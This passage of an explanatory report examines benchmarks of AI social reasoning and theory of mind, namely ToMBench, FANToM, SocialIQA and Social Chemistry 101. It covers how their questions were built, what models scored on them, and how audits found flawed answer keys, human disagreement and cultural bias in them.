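The third question only tests whether the model has followed the story, while the first two require several inferences. Xiao Ming was away, so he has probably not heard the result, but Xiao Hong talks as if he had. He therefore learns from the winner that he has lost, and hears her judgement of his work at the same time. Her quick retreat suggests that she has realised this. Knowing who was in which room is not enough to infer these unstated steps, because the reader also has to know how a disappointed child would take such a comment.

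The fourth question is less clear. A faux pas is unintentional by definition, so the expected answer is presumably that she doesn't know. But the story doesn't rule out that she does, and classmates often know such things about each other. Unclear questions like this may partly explain why the students did badly when Chen and colleagues scored whole stories, as ToMi does. On faux-pas stories, the students' score fell from 80.4 to 47.1 per cent.

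### Has any model passed the human baseline?

The best of the ten models in the original study, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, averaged 75.3 per cent on the eight tasks, about ten points below the students. Its results varied widely. It scored 97.5 per cent on the second-order belief questions in Chinese, compared with the students' 81, probably because those stories follow a familiar pattern.

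GPT-4 did well on questions about emotions only when people reacted as expected. If a question asks how a boy feels when he gets a bicycle for his birthday, a model can rely on the fact that presents make children happy. On such questions GPT-4 scored 97 per cent in Chinese and the students scored 93. If the boy was hoping for a computer, that assumption gives the wrong answer. On these less typical reactions GPT-4 scored 64 per cent and the students 94. A reader who worked out the boy's feelings from what he wanted would find both kinds of question about equally easy, as the students did.

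Scores have since risen. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) reported 81.8 per cent for OpenAI's o3, 80.3 for o4-mini, 80.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and 79.7 for GPT-4o. All four scored below the students' 85.4, but they date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether the leading models of 2026 have passed the students. Gong and colleagues also limited most models to 2,048 tokens of output, which may have cut some reasoning short. In each family they compared, models that reason at length before answering did better on ToMBench than those that don't. In 2024, by contrast, asking a model to think step by step almost never helped.

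Results on related questions suggest that the familiar tasks have become easy. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,513 questions of 46 types, and GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max both scored over 80 per cent. The 22 models tested included some old and weak ones, but their average accuracy on a question type from earlier benchmarks was most often between 90 and 100 per cent. These results can't show that a model would beat the students on ToMBench, because the questions aren't ToMBench's and GPT-5.1 drafted many of them.

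Tong and colleagues used text to test percepts, which ToMBench misses. For example, they asked what a scene looks like from where someone else is standing. The models' median accuracy on percepts was about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

The gap between models and people also reappears on harder questions in ToMBench's format. On ToMBench-Hard, *Social-R1* (2026) reports 89 per cent for people and 52 per cent for Qwen3-32B, which scored 77.5 per cent on the original in Gong and colleagues' study. On questions about intentions, the model scored 34 per cent and people 90. Since people did no worse on the hard set than the students had on the original, its questions seem to be hard mainly for models. A model could therefore score above 85.4 per cent on ToMBench and still fall far behind people on harder questions of the same kind.

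### Who was out of the room

FANToM's questions are all about who knows what after a conversation that someone partly missed. In one example, Kailey leaves a group to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally about her new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey comes back, but nobody mentions the breed again, so she doesn't know it and the other three do. The model is given the whole conversation and, as in the Sally-Anne marble test, must not assume that the absent character knows everything in it.

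From a plain factual question (what breed is Linda's dog?), Kim and colleagues derive six types of question about the same piece of information:

| Question type | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, in the model's own words | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know |
| Belief, with two options | The same question | She doesn't know |
| Who can answer, as a list | Who knows the correct answer to the factual question? | Linda, David, Sally |
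| Who can answer, yes or no | Does David know the correct answer? (asked about each person) | Yes for all but Kailey |
| Who has the information, as a list | Who knows that the dog is a golden retriever? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who has the information, yes or no | Does Sally know this? (asked about each person) | Yes for all but Kailey |

The "who has the information" questions state the breed, but for the two "who can answer" types the model has to find it in the conversation before working out who heard it. In the belief questions, the wrong option shares more words with the conversation than the right one, so a model that picks the option with the most shared words will say that Kailey expects a golden retriever. A program marks the free answers by whether their meaning is closer to the right option or the wrong one.

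The belief questions aren't enough on their own. They always concern the person who was away, and the right answer is often that this person doesn't know, so a model could get many of them right by always giving that answer. The lists and yes-or-no questions expose this habit, because a model that assumed nobody knew would be wrong about Linda, who owns the dog.

FANToM has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations, but these are less like real talk than one would expect from the argument against narrators. An older OpenAI model wrote them, using a list of 64 reasons for leaving a conversation, such as an expiring parking meter. It was told to make every departure and return explicit, so these conversations also contain clear cues about who is present. The speakers are strangers making small talk. In a real group, Kailey might know about the dog without hearing the conversation, because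 Sally texted her a photo or because she met it last week.

### Every answer right, or no credit

FANToM's main score applies ToMi's all-or-nothing rule to each piece of information, so a model gets credit only if it answers every question about that information correctly. Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it gets some of these questions right but fails others that depend on the same reasoning.

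An example with two hypothetical models shows why this score can differ so much from ordinary accuracy. Each model answers five questions about each of ten pieces of information and gets 40 of the 50 right.

| | Where the ten mistakes fall | Single-question accuracy | Full-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | One in every set | 80% | 0% |
| Model B | All in two sets | 80% | 80% |

Ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish Model A from Model B. Model B answers every question correctly in eight situations and fails on two, while Model A gives contradictory answers in every situation. For instance, it answers that Kailey doesn't know the breed and then lists her among those who do.

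A model can get a low full-set score without being like Model A, because even occasional mistakes make a long set hard to complete. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a set of n questions with probability pⁿ. Without the free answer, which the human participants didn't have to give, the Kailey set has eleven questions: one about her belief, two lists, and two yes-or-no questions for each of four people. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would complete 0.9¹¹, or about 31 per cent, of such sets. To match the human score of 87.5 per cent, it would have to be right nearly 99 per cent of the time.

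The strongest model in 2023 that had not been trained on the benchmark was a June version of GPT-4 that reasoned step by step. It chose the right belief 80.6 per cent of the time but answered every question in a set correctly for only 26.6 per cent of sets. It had most trouble with the lists, getting 51 per cent fully correct when listing who could answer a question and 64 per cent when listing who had the information. When Kim and colleagues gave it whole conversations instead of only the relevant part, it completed 15.4 per cent of sets.

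The model's published scores allow a rough check on whether its mistakes were independent. It chose the right belief in 80.6 per cent of cases, got everything right about who could answer in 40.2 per cent, and got everything right about who had the information in 57.7 per cent. If these successes had been unrelated, it would have completed about 19 per cent of sets. It completed 26.6 per cent, so its correct answers tended to fall in the same sets, but it was still far below people. The human score is limited too, since it comes from 11 student volunteers who completed 28 of 32 sets.

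More recent full-set scores are scarce. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), expense and environmental impact ruled out a plan to run such benchmarks on new reasoning models. *OSCToM* (2026) reports 76.0 per cent accuracy on FANToM for a specially trained model with eight billion parameters, but "accuracy" could refer to any of several FANToM scores, which ranged from 27 to 81 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023. The 26.6 per cent is best treated as a historical result, since current models may well do much better.

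### Breadth against consistency

The two benchmarks rely on different kinds of evidence that a model is inferring mental states. ToMBench covers many kinds of situation, because a trick that works for hidden objects is unlikely to also work for white lies and birthday disappointments. FANToM checks whether a model's answers are consistent across question formats, because a model that has worked out what a character missed in a conversation should be able to answer correctly in any of them.

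ToMBench's breadth helps expose uneven ability, as the two kinds of emotion question did. But some of its abilities have only 20 questions, so one answer moves the score by five points. Each correct choice is also weak evidence, because the options may have guided it. Gong and colleagues had models reason before seeing the options, then match their conclusion to one of them. This didn't help on ToMBench, and the failures show why. In one story, two children are watching others in a playground, and one of them smiles at the other. The model concluded that the smile might signal agreement to go to the park. That was a reasonable guess, but the relevant option was a suggestion to make new friends. Many of ToMBench's questions have sensible answers beyond the four options, so choosing the listed answer shows less ability than thinking of it without seeing the options.

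Consistency across related questions is harder to train than accuracy on one type of question. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Flan-T5-XL, on FANToM and tested it on new topics. It chose the right belief 93.4 per cent of the time, almost level with people at 93.8, but answered every question correctly in only 53.7 per cent of sets. That was still twice GPT-4's score, so training on similar conversations can raise consistency too. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model can recognise a hint, because FANToM tests whether it can track who heard what.

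Chen and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by scoring whole ToMBench stories. The students' average fell from 85.4 to 71.8 per cent, and their lead over the best model grew from 10.1 to 16.2 points. However, a low story score on ToMBench may reflect a gap in one ability, or a doubtful question, as easily as inconsistency. FANToM's questions all depend on one fact, so a mixture of right and wrong answers usually contains a contradiction. In ToMBench's story about the writing competition, a model could spot the tactless remark and still misjudge what Xiao Hong knew without contradicting itself.

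### Outside the conversation

ToMBench and FANToM are both static benchmarks, so the model reads about other people's interactions but never takes part in them. The ToMBench paper warns that a model that answers the benchmark's questions well may not do as well when interacting with people.

FANToM comes close to a social situation, but the model never has to tell Kailey what she missed or, in her place, choose between asking about the dog and going along with the conversation. In the school story, the model can identify the hurtful sentence, but it never has to speak to Xiao Ming on Monday morning, and it might well say the same thing if it did.

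## Everyday social judgement: SocialIQA and Social Chemistry 101

To recognise that Xiao Hong's remark is tactless, a reader has to know something about how disappointed children feel, which the story doesn't state. SocialIQA and Social Chemistry 101 are mostly about this kind of unstated knowledge, or social commonsense. Zhou and colleagues later drew on both for SOTOPIA's scenarios, so the opinions of the people who wrote the two datasets carried over into that benchmark.

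### How a spilled dinner becomes a question

SocialIQA's questions are based on *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 877,000 short descriptions of what tends to come before or after everyday events. The collection covers about 24,000 events, written with placeholders instead of names, as in "PersonX pays for PersonY's ___". Nine types of link connect an event to its descriptions. Some concern the person who acts, who may be generous or get thanked afterwards. Others concern the people affected, who may want to see PersonX again. According to *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), which used SocialIQA to test large language models, six of the nine types are about the person who acts and three are about everyone else.

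Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, paid crowd workers to turn these events into questions. The spilled food shows the steps:

1. A worker takes the ATOMIC event "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" and makes it a sentence by adding a name and an object: Alex spilled food all over the floor.
2. Another worker adds detail (Alex had just prepared the food, and it made a huge mess) and adapts a ready-made question, such as what Alex will want to do next. The worker then writes two right answers, such as "mop up", and two wrong ones of similar length and style.
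3. Further workers see the same context with a different question, such as what Alex needed to do before this, and write two right answers to it, for example "get ready to eat". These become wrong answers to the original question.
4. A program picks one right answer at random and keeps the two wrong answers that follow least from it.
5. Three workers answer the finished question. For the development and test sets, five more do so. Sap and colleagues discarded questions without a majority answer, and used a program that recognises writing style to remove easy questions from these two sets.

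SocialIQA has 33,410 training questions, 1,954 development questions and 2,224 test questions. All questions based on the same ATOMIC event are in the same set, so no event appears in both the training and test questions.

About 29 per cent of SocialIQA's questions ask what someone will want to do next, 21 per cent how someone will feel, 15 per cent how you would describe someone, and 12 per cent why someone did something. The rest ask what someone needed to do first or what will happen to them.

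### Wrong answers that were right elsewhere

The third step removes a shortcut that would let a model score well without understanding the story. People who write wrong answers on purpose tend to leave traces, such as extra negatives or a gloomier tone, and a model can learn to avoid answers with those traces. "Get ready to eat" has none of them because its writer was trying to give a correct answer.

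To check this, Sap and colleagues used an existing word list to score the words in the answers for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. The switched answers differed from the correct answers by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, half of what is usually called a small effect. The deliberately wrong answers differed more in pleasantness and sense of control.

Switched answers also make the questions usefully harder, because a model has to keep track of which person and time the question is about. BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, often failed to do this. When Remy was checking in at a hotel, it predicted that Remy would next want to "arrive at a hotel". When Alex beat the older and stronger Aubrey at arm wrestling, it answered that Alex would feel ashamed, which would suit Aubrey better. A switched answer can also turn out to be correct, since something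 that was true before an event can be true after it. Alex might well mop up and then get ready to eat. The workers' votes were supposed to catch such cases.

The shortcut didn't disappear completely. Sap and colleagues trained BERT-large on the full questions, and it got 66.0 per cent on the development set. With only the three answers, and without the story or the question, it still got 45.5 per cent, when chance is 33.3. Over a third of its lead over chance therefore came from something in the answers themselves, so SocialIQA isn't a pure test of social reasoning.

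### From 64.5 per cent to the low eighties

The best model in the original study, BERT-large, scored 64.5 per cent on the test set, while people scored 84 per cent. The human score comes from three new workers, who answered 900 of the test questions. Sap and colleagues estimated from BERT's learning curve that it would need nearly a million training examples to pass 80 per cent. Later models passed 80 per cent, but they were far larger and were trained on far more text.

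SocialIQA was also useful as training data at the time. Training BERT-large on it first raised the model's best score on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, from 80.8 to 83.4 per cent. Training first on SWAG instead, a commonsense dataset of similar size, lowered the best score to 76.2 per cent.

Developers still report SocialIQA scores, mainly for base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. For example, in November 2026 LLM Reference's *SocialIQA* page, which collects scores from developers' documents, recorded 80.1 per cent for Tencent's Hy4 flash Base, taken from Tencent's model card. The same row of the card lists four comparison scores, ranging from 72.5 to 82.7, so Tencent's new model did not have the highest score.

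The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where several of SocialIQA's authors worked, gives a fuller comparison in its *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)*. In the table below, BERT's score comes from the original study, the scores for Gopher, Chinchilla and Hy4 from LLM Reference, and the others from Ai2.

| Model | Developer | How it took the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Google | After training on SocialIQA | 64.5% |
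| Gopher, 280 billion parameters | Google DeepMind | No examples | 50.6% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | Google DeepMind | No examples | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Meta | Multiple choice | 77.0% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | Ai2 | Multiple choice | 80.3% |
| Olmo Hybrid, 7 billion | Ai2 | Multiple choice | 81.1% |
| Granite 3.3, 8 billion | IBM | Multiple choice | 83.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Alibaba | Multiple choice | 83.3% |
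| Hy4 flash Base | Tencent | Apparently no examples | 80.1% |

Gopher had over 800 times as many parameters as BERT-large but scored 14 points lower, most likely because BERT-large had been trained on more than 33,000 similar questions. A difference between scores in two columns of a model card can therefore reflect the test format as much as the model. Newer models may also have been trained on these questions, which have been public since 2019.

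Ai2's figures are easier to compare, because its table uses the same version of the test for all twelve models. The models' SocialIQA scores range only from 76.3 to 83.3 per cent, while their mathematics scores range from 29.2 to 67.2. On a set of about 2,000 questions, a score near 80 has a margin of error of almost two points, so Olmo Hybrid's lead of 0.8 points over Olmo 3 may be due to chance. SocialIQA can show that a small base model has picked up ordinary social knowledge, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good models, especially since some of the answers marked correct are doubtful.

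SocialIQA has also been used in research on training data. Ai2 describes a study by Matlin and Chakraborty that traces Olmo 3's behaviour to the kinds of document it learned from. They sampled about 5.7 million documents from 576 categories and measured how much each one influenced the model's answers on four benchmarks, including SocialIQA. For this purpose, the benchmark only has to be a recognisable sample of social questions, even if they are easy.

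### Rules of thumb

SocialIQA's questions are about what people will probably do or feel, while Social Chemistry 101 covers what they should do, or at least what others will think of their actions. Its basic unit is the rule of thumb, which Forbes and colleagues define as a judgement of an action. In the rule about the blender, the action is running it at 5am and the judgement is "it's rude". A worker given a situation in which a wife tells her husband not to buy his dream boat could write "It's mean to squash someone's dreams", but "Boats are expensive" wouldn't count as a rule because it doesn't judge anyone's conduct.

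The 104,000 situations come from four places:

- r/AmItheAsshole, a forum on Reddit where people ask whether they behaved badly (30,000 post titles)
- r/confessions, another Reddit forum (32,000 post titles)
- ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories (30,000 single sentences)
- Dear Abby, an American advice column (12,000 headlines)

Workers saw only the title or sentence. A worker writing rules for "banning my ex from my Spotify account" didn't know who paid for the account or how the relationship had ended. Forbes and colleagues also left out the forum's votes on who was in the wrong. These choices keep the rules general but omit most of what people on the forum would argue about.

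Each worker wrote one to five rules per situation, as if explaining the basics of acceptable behaviour to a five-year-old. A rule had to make sense on its own and apply to other situations, so "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" was too specific.

Rules for the same situation may contradict each other, which a multiple-choice test could hardly allow. For example, the dataset keeps three rules for a situation in which the narrator asks her boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex: it is fine to ask a partner to stop doing something that makes you uncomfortable, it isn't right to tell people who they can spend time with, and the boyfriend should make sure his partner doesn't feel less important than his ex.

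### One rule with all its labels

Other workers then labelled each rule on a dozen attributes. Most rules got only one set of labels, but Forbes and colleagues had 50 people label the same 400 rules to see how much their labels differed. A copy of the data on Hugging Face includes 22 of the 50 sets for one of these rules. The situation, taken from a story, is "After I cleaned everything, I made dinner and another mess." The rule is "Making dinner is economical as opposed to eating out."

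An annotator first splits the rule into an action ("making dinner instead of eating out") and a judgement ("it's economical"), then answers the questions below. The third column shows all of one annotator's labels, and the fourth shows the totals for all 22 annotators.

| Attribute | What the annotator decides | One annotator | All annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Is it morality, a social norm, advice, or just how things are? (several allowed) | Advice | How things are 14, advice 10, social norm 2, morality 1 |
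| Moral foundation | Does it involve care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity? (several allowed) | None | None 18, care 3, fairness 1, purity 1 |
| Expected agreement with the rule | How many people would agree? | 75–90% | 75–90%: 15; nearly everyone: 7 |
| Target | Who should follow the rule? | The narrator | The narrator 22 |
| Agency | Do you do this, or does it happen to you? | You do it | You do it 21, it happens to you 1 |
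| Social judgement | How good or bad is the action, according to the rule? | Good | Expected or OK 12, good 8, bad 1 |
| Expected agreement with the judgement | How many people would agree with it? | 75–90% | 75–90%: 13; nearly everyone: 6; about half: 1; 5–25%: 1 |
| Legality | Is it legal where you live? | Legal | Legal 21 |
| Cultural pressure | Do people around you push for or against it? | Neither | Neither 15, for 6 |
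| Person | Whom does the action concern? | The narrator | The narrator 21 |
| Taking action | Is that person actually doing it? | Yes, explicitly | Explicitly 19, probably 1, can't tell 1 |

The later rows have 21 answers because one annotator marked making dinner as something that happens to you, and that annotator's remaining labels for the action are blank. The lone "bad" looks like a mistake, because the annotator who gave it split the rule in the wrong place and recorded "as opposed to eating out" as the judgement.

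Even for such a harmless rule, 12 people chose "expected or OK" and eight chose "good". With a single annotator, the label in the dataset would have depended partly on luck. The corpus has about 365,000 sets of labels for 292,000 rules, so most rules had only one annotator.

Some labels also mean less than their names suggest. For social judgement, Forbes and colleagues told annotators to record what the rule's writer meant, even if they disagreed, so filtering the data for actions labelled "bad" returns actions that the rule's writer considered bad. Annotators could register their own doubts under expected agreement, but that label is their guess about other people's views, which nobody polled. They answered cultural pressure from their own experience and that of people they knew.

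### Scoring a rule that nobody has written before

Social Chemistry 101 can be used to test how well models write social rules, rather than how well they answer questions. Forbes and colleagues held back a tenth of the situations for development and another tenth for testing, then had models write rules for situations they hadn't seen. In an easier version, the model also chose the labels, while in a harder version it was given labels such as "bad" and "strong pressure against" and had to write a rule that fitted them.

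In Social Chemistry 101, people rated how relevant each model-written rule was to its situation, on a scale from 1 to 3. They also labelled the rules themselves, and each model got a score from 0 to 1 for how well its labels matched theirs. Of the models tested, all now obsolete, Google's T5 scored highest for relevance in the easier version of the task, with 2.78 to 2.53 for OpenAI's GPT-2 XL. Copying a rule from the most similar training situation scored 2.00.

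GPT-2 XL's labels scored 0.51 for social judgement, 0.45 for cultural pressure and 0.42 for expected agreement with the rule. Forbes and colleagues also tested a baseline that ignored the situation and returned a random rule from the dataset, with the labels a person had given it. Raters found these rules irrelevant, as expected, scoring them 1.25 for relevance. The human labels scored only 0.57, 0.53 and 0.48 on the same three attributes. GPT-2 XL therefore labelled rules nearly as well as another person would have, and most of its apparent failure was disagreement between people.

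Automatic scoring works less well for this task. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text, on a scale up to 100. GPT-2 XL's rules scored 6.5 and T5's 10.8. Such low scores don't necessarily mean the rules are bad, as an example from slides by Forbes and colleagues shows. For "Paying off my husband's loans without asking", a worker had written that you should help your partner financially. The model wrote "It's expected that partners should agree on how to handle the family finances." The worker's rule supports what the narrator did and the model's rule casts doubt on it, yet both are reasonable, and the model's rule got an A in the slides. Its rule for tattooing a sleeping boyfriend, that it's wrong to do something that could hurt your significant other, got a C+ for being too generic. A human reader can tell that the tattoo rule misses the point about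 consent, but BLEU can't because it only counts shared words and phrases.

### Whose norms are these?

The rules in Social Chemistry 101 reflect the judgements of the 137 workers who wrote and labelled them. Of these workers, 89 per cent identified as white and 7 per cent as Black, and 94 per cent had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Forbes and colleagues say they set out to study the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America and left other countries to future work. They note that people in many places would judge punching someone in much the same way, but whether to greet someone with a kiss on the cheek depends heavily on where you are.

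Social Chemistry 101 presents its corpus as descriptive. The corpus records what some people think about how to behave, in the tradition of research that asks people for moral judgements, and doesn't try to settle what is right. The paper also uses it without assuming that the rules are correct. It has its model write rules for 50,000 news headlines from 2018 and compares the results with each outlet's politics. Left-leaning headlines were linked more with fairness and care, and right-leaning ones with loyalty and sanctity, as earlier psychological research would predict. The correlations were tiny, none larger than 0.05 for any moral foundation.

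The wording of the rules in Social Chemistry 101 makes them easy to misread as instructions. "It's rude to exclude others from a get-together" accurately records one worker's opinion, but it reads like advice to everyone. Writing for an imaginary five-year-old encourages such unqualified statements, since few people would add "at least where I live" for a child. A model that learns from the rules then produces equally unqualified statements for users anywhere in the world. Scoring adds to the problem if the raters share the writers' background, because the model that best reproduces their shared views will get the highest marks.

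The contradictory rules and the agreement labels help only partly. A developer could drop the rules that few people were expected to accept, or have a model mention when a judgement is controversial. But those expectations came from the same 137 people. An American annotator may judge well how many Americans would object to a cheek kiss but not know how many people in Marseille would.

Even within this group, on the 400 rules with 50 annotators each, women, city dwellers and people from Democratic-leaning states expected slightly more agreement with the rules than others did. The public dataset doesn't include the annotators' backgrounds, so for *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), which used the same 400 rules, the researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the annotators' gender, age and income. These details allow comparisons between groups of American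 workers. Most annotators had lived in the same country for years, so finding out how far the rules hold elsewhere would require asking people in other countries the same questions.

SocialIQA has the same problem, but it is harder to see because the answer key removes disagreement instead of recording it. *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020) was an early attempt to extend ATOMIC, the source of SocialIQA's events, to differences between cultures, with a focus on rituals. Such differences could affect scores on the arm-wrestling question, in which Alex has beaten Aubrey, who is older and stronger. The options for how Alex feels are "they need to practice more", "ashamed" and "boastful", and the expected answer is "boastful". Someone taught never to outdo an older person might think Alex would be embarrassed and choose "ashamed", which would be scored as a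 failure to understand people.

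## Wrong answer keys, human disagreement and shortcuts

Three faults can distort an accuracy figure. The answer key can be plainly wrong, people can disagree about the answer (for example, about how Alex feels after winning at arm wrestling), or a model can find the right answer without making the inference the question's writer intended.

Suppose ten people answer three two-option questions, and the answer key marks A as correct for all three. A model also answers each question many times without seeing the story.

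| Question | People who choose A | People who choose B | Model's choice without the story | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | A about half the time | The key is wrong |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | A about half the time | People differ |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | A nearly always | There is a shortcut |

If a question's answer key is wrong, a careful reader loses a mark. If people disagree about the answer, a mark shows only that the model sides with those who chose the keyed answer. If the question has a shortcut, a model can earn the mark without understanding the story. Polling people reveals wrong keys and disagreement but not shortcuts, because everyone agrees with the key on those questions. Testing the model with the story hidden reveals shortcuts but not the other two faults.

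### Audits of the answer keys

For *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025; published at a conference in March 2026), two researchers checked three benchmarks by hand, covering all 1,954 questions in SocialIQA's development set, 600 questions on 100 newly generated ToMi stories, and FauxPas-EAI. FauxPas-EAI has 44 short stories, 20 of them from a clinical test. Half of the stories contain a faux pas, and every story has four questions similar to those about Xiao Hong's remark.

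A review of SocialIQA found flaws in 576 questions, or 29.5 per cent. Structural flaws, such as duplicated options or broken grammar, affected 85 questions. Another 361 had semantic flaws, such as an action credited to the wrong person or wording so vague that several answers were equally good. The other 130 had pragmatic flaws, where the answers didn't fit how people normally behave or feel. The review found problems in only four FauxPas-EAI stories. One question there depended on whether a teacher knew a pupil's parent, which readers could only guess.

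Mousavi and colleagues found that the answer key contradicted the story for 50 of the 600 ToMi questions, or about 8 per cent. They also found 21 stories with the wrong type label, such as a false-belief story labelled as true belief, and 45 with the characters' roles mixed up. The last two kinds of mistake can spoil comparisons between types of story or belief, but they don't necessarily make any answer wrong. The scoring program also rejected some fair answers. Models had to reply in one word, and about 30 per cent of the rejected replies named the room instead of the container, such as "kitchen" when the plum was in a basket in the kitchen.

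The researchers then removed the flawed questions from SocialIQA and FauxPas-EAI, corrected ToMi's labels and roles, and accepted room names as answers. These are the scores before and after those changes, as percentages of questions. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | SocialIQA before | SocialIQA after | ToMi before | ToMi after | FauxPas-EAI before | FauxPas-EAI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
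| GPT-3 | 56 | 63 | 47 | 69 | 60 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 75 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 81 | 90 | 70 | 85 | 82 | 84 |
| o1-preview | 80 | 92 | 76 | 86 | 70 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71 | 79 | 68 | 81 | 61 | 60 |

On SocialIQA, GPT-4 scored one point higher than o1-preview before the cleaning and two points lower afterwards. Its original lead came entirely from the discarded questions, whose listed answers were doubtful. Based on the scores, GPT-4 matched the answer key on about 60 per cent of those questions, compared with about 51 per cent for o1-preview.

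Mousavi and colleagues describe o1-preview's 92 per cent as better than human accuracy, but the human score of 87 per cent comes from the uncleaned questions, and people would presumably also have done better without the flawed ones. The reviewers also used odd-looking model errors to find flawed questions, so the cleaning may have removed too many of the questions that models got wrong.

Scores on FauxPas-EAI hardly changed after cleaning, but they did change when models saw all four questions about a story in sequence, as people do. The share of clinical stories for which GPT-4 answered all four questions correctly rose from 39 to 67 per cent, a gain of only about five stories because 18 were left after cleaning. On the 22 newer stories, o1-preview did slightly worse with the extra context.

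Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, used ordinary readers instead of expert reviewers. They took 125 questions from SocialIQA and had five people rate each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Nobody rated two answers to the same question, so the raters couldn't compare them. One question asks how Ash will feel after failing a test, retaking it and making up for the failure. "Proud" got an average rating of 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" isn't the answer in the key.

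The top-rated answer differed from the key on 28 questions, or 22.4 per cent of the sample. On such questions, nine models matched the key 53.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 84.1 per cent on the rest. People also did worse on them, scoring 71.2 per cent compared with 94.4 per cent on the rest.

This doesn't mean that 28 keys were wrong. When Palta and colleagues showed people all the options together, as in the original test, the majority choice matched the key in over 87 per cent of cases. Two answers can both be likely, and "proud" finished ahead of "relieved" by three rating points among five people. The most common problems found on inspection of the 28 were ambiguity and answers that didn't fit the question.

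Estimates of the share of faulty questions in SocialIQA range from 29.5 per cent, when reviewers looked for any flaw, to less than 13 per cent, when people voted afresh on the answers. The vote comes closest to measuring how many answer keys are wrong. The higher figures include many questions whose keyed answer is defensible but not clearly better than the alternatives.

### What a two-point lead is worth

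Doubtful questions matter most when two models have similar scores. Let d be the fraction of questions that are doubtful, s a model's accuracy on the sound ones, and k the fraction of doubtful ones on which it matches the answer key. Its overall accuracy is (1 − d)s + dk. If two models do equally well on the sound questions, the gap between their scores is d(k₁ − k₂).

If 22.4 per cent of questions are doubtful, Palta and colleagues' figure, a model can gain a two-point lead by matching the key on those questions 9 points more often than its rival. A three-point lead requires about 13 points. The nine models in their study scored from 38.5 to 73.1 per cent on such questions, so differences of this size are common. Even if only 13 per cent of questions are doubtful, a gap of about 15 points on them would produce a two-point lead. The 2.2-point gap between Qwen3 and Olmo Hybrid in Ai2's comparison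 could therefore come entirely from questions without a clear answer.

Yi 9B and Yi 34B, two models in the study from the Chinese company 01.AI, show this. Both scored 87.0 per cent overall, but Yi 34B scored higher on the sound questions (94.4 per cent to 91.0) and lower on the doubtful ones (61.5 to 73.1). Judging by the percentages, there were only 26 doubtful questions, so Yi 9B led on them by three questions, which was enough to cancel out Yi 34B's lead on the rest in the overall score.

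The doubtful questions also lower the highest meaningful score. A model that answered every sound question correctly, and matched the answer key on the doubtful ones as often as people do, would score about 94 per cent. It could score much higher only by matching the key on doubtful questions more often than people do, perhaps because it had memorised the answers.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that poorly written questions can also change model rankings. The researchers used language models to check twelve multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. On SocialIQA, ten leading models of 2025 and earlier averaged 97 per cent on questions that broke at most one rule and 79 per cent on the others. Those averages imply that around nine in ten SocialIQA questions broke two or more rules, so this standard is far stricter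 than requiring a correct answer key. Dropping the badly written questions across the twelve benchmarks moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first, and changed the rankings more than dropping the same number of questions at random.

### When people give different answers

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) took 30 questions from each of ten tests and gave them to 240 people, each of whom answered the questions from one test. For 80 of the 300 questions (26.67 per cent), fewer than half of the participants favoured the answer in the key. Papers on social benchmarks sometimes report this result as 26 per cent of benchmark items getting less than 50 per cent human agreement.

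The ten tests included SocialIQA, ToMBench's ambiguous stories and a theory-of-mind test called BigToM, but also tests of irony, dark humour and whether the same film character speaks two lines of dialogue, so the overall result isn't an estimate for social intelligence benchmarks in general. Agreement with the answer key was 82 per cent on BigToM, 68 per cent on SocialIQA and 53 per cent on the ambiguous stories.

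The last figure is surprising because the graduate students who took ToMBench scored 95 per cent on the ambiguous stories. The students answered in Chinese and chose one option, whereas Ying and colleagues' participants rated every option on a sliding scale, and the option they rated highest counted as their answer. Ying and colleagues also list few judgements: 120 for the 30 ambiguous stories, or four per story, and six per question for SocialIQA. If exactly 68 per cent of all people agreed with the key on every SocialIQA question, agreement in panels of six would still fall below half on about 9 per cent of the questions by chance.

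Low agreement with the key can also mean that people agree with each other on a different answer. In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024), a program wrote stories about emotions and assigned the answers from psychological theory. On one group of questions, participants agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time but with the program's answer only 41 per cent of the time. This suggests a wrong key more than real disagreement, and the researchers replaced the program's answers with the participants' most common choice.

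For other questions, no replacement would help. In a SocialIQA question that Ying and colleagues discuss, Jan searches the house because she is scared that there could be a robber. The question is why she did this, and the options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure". The second is marked correct, but most participants thought that all three were very likely. They agreed about Jan and had to choose between the options only because of the format.

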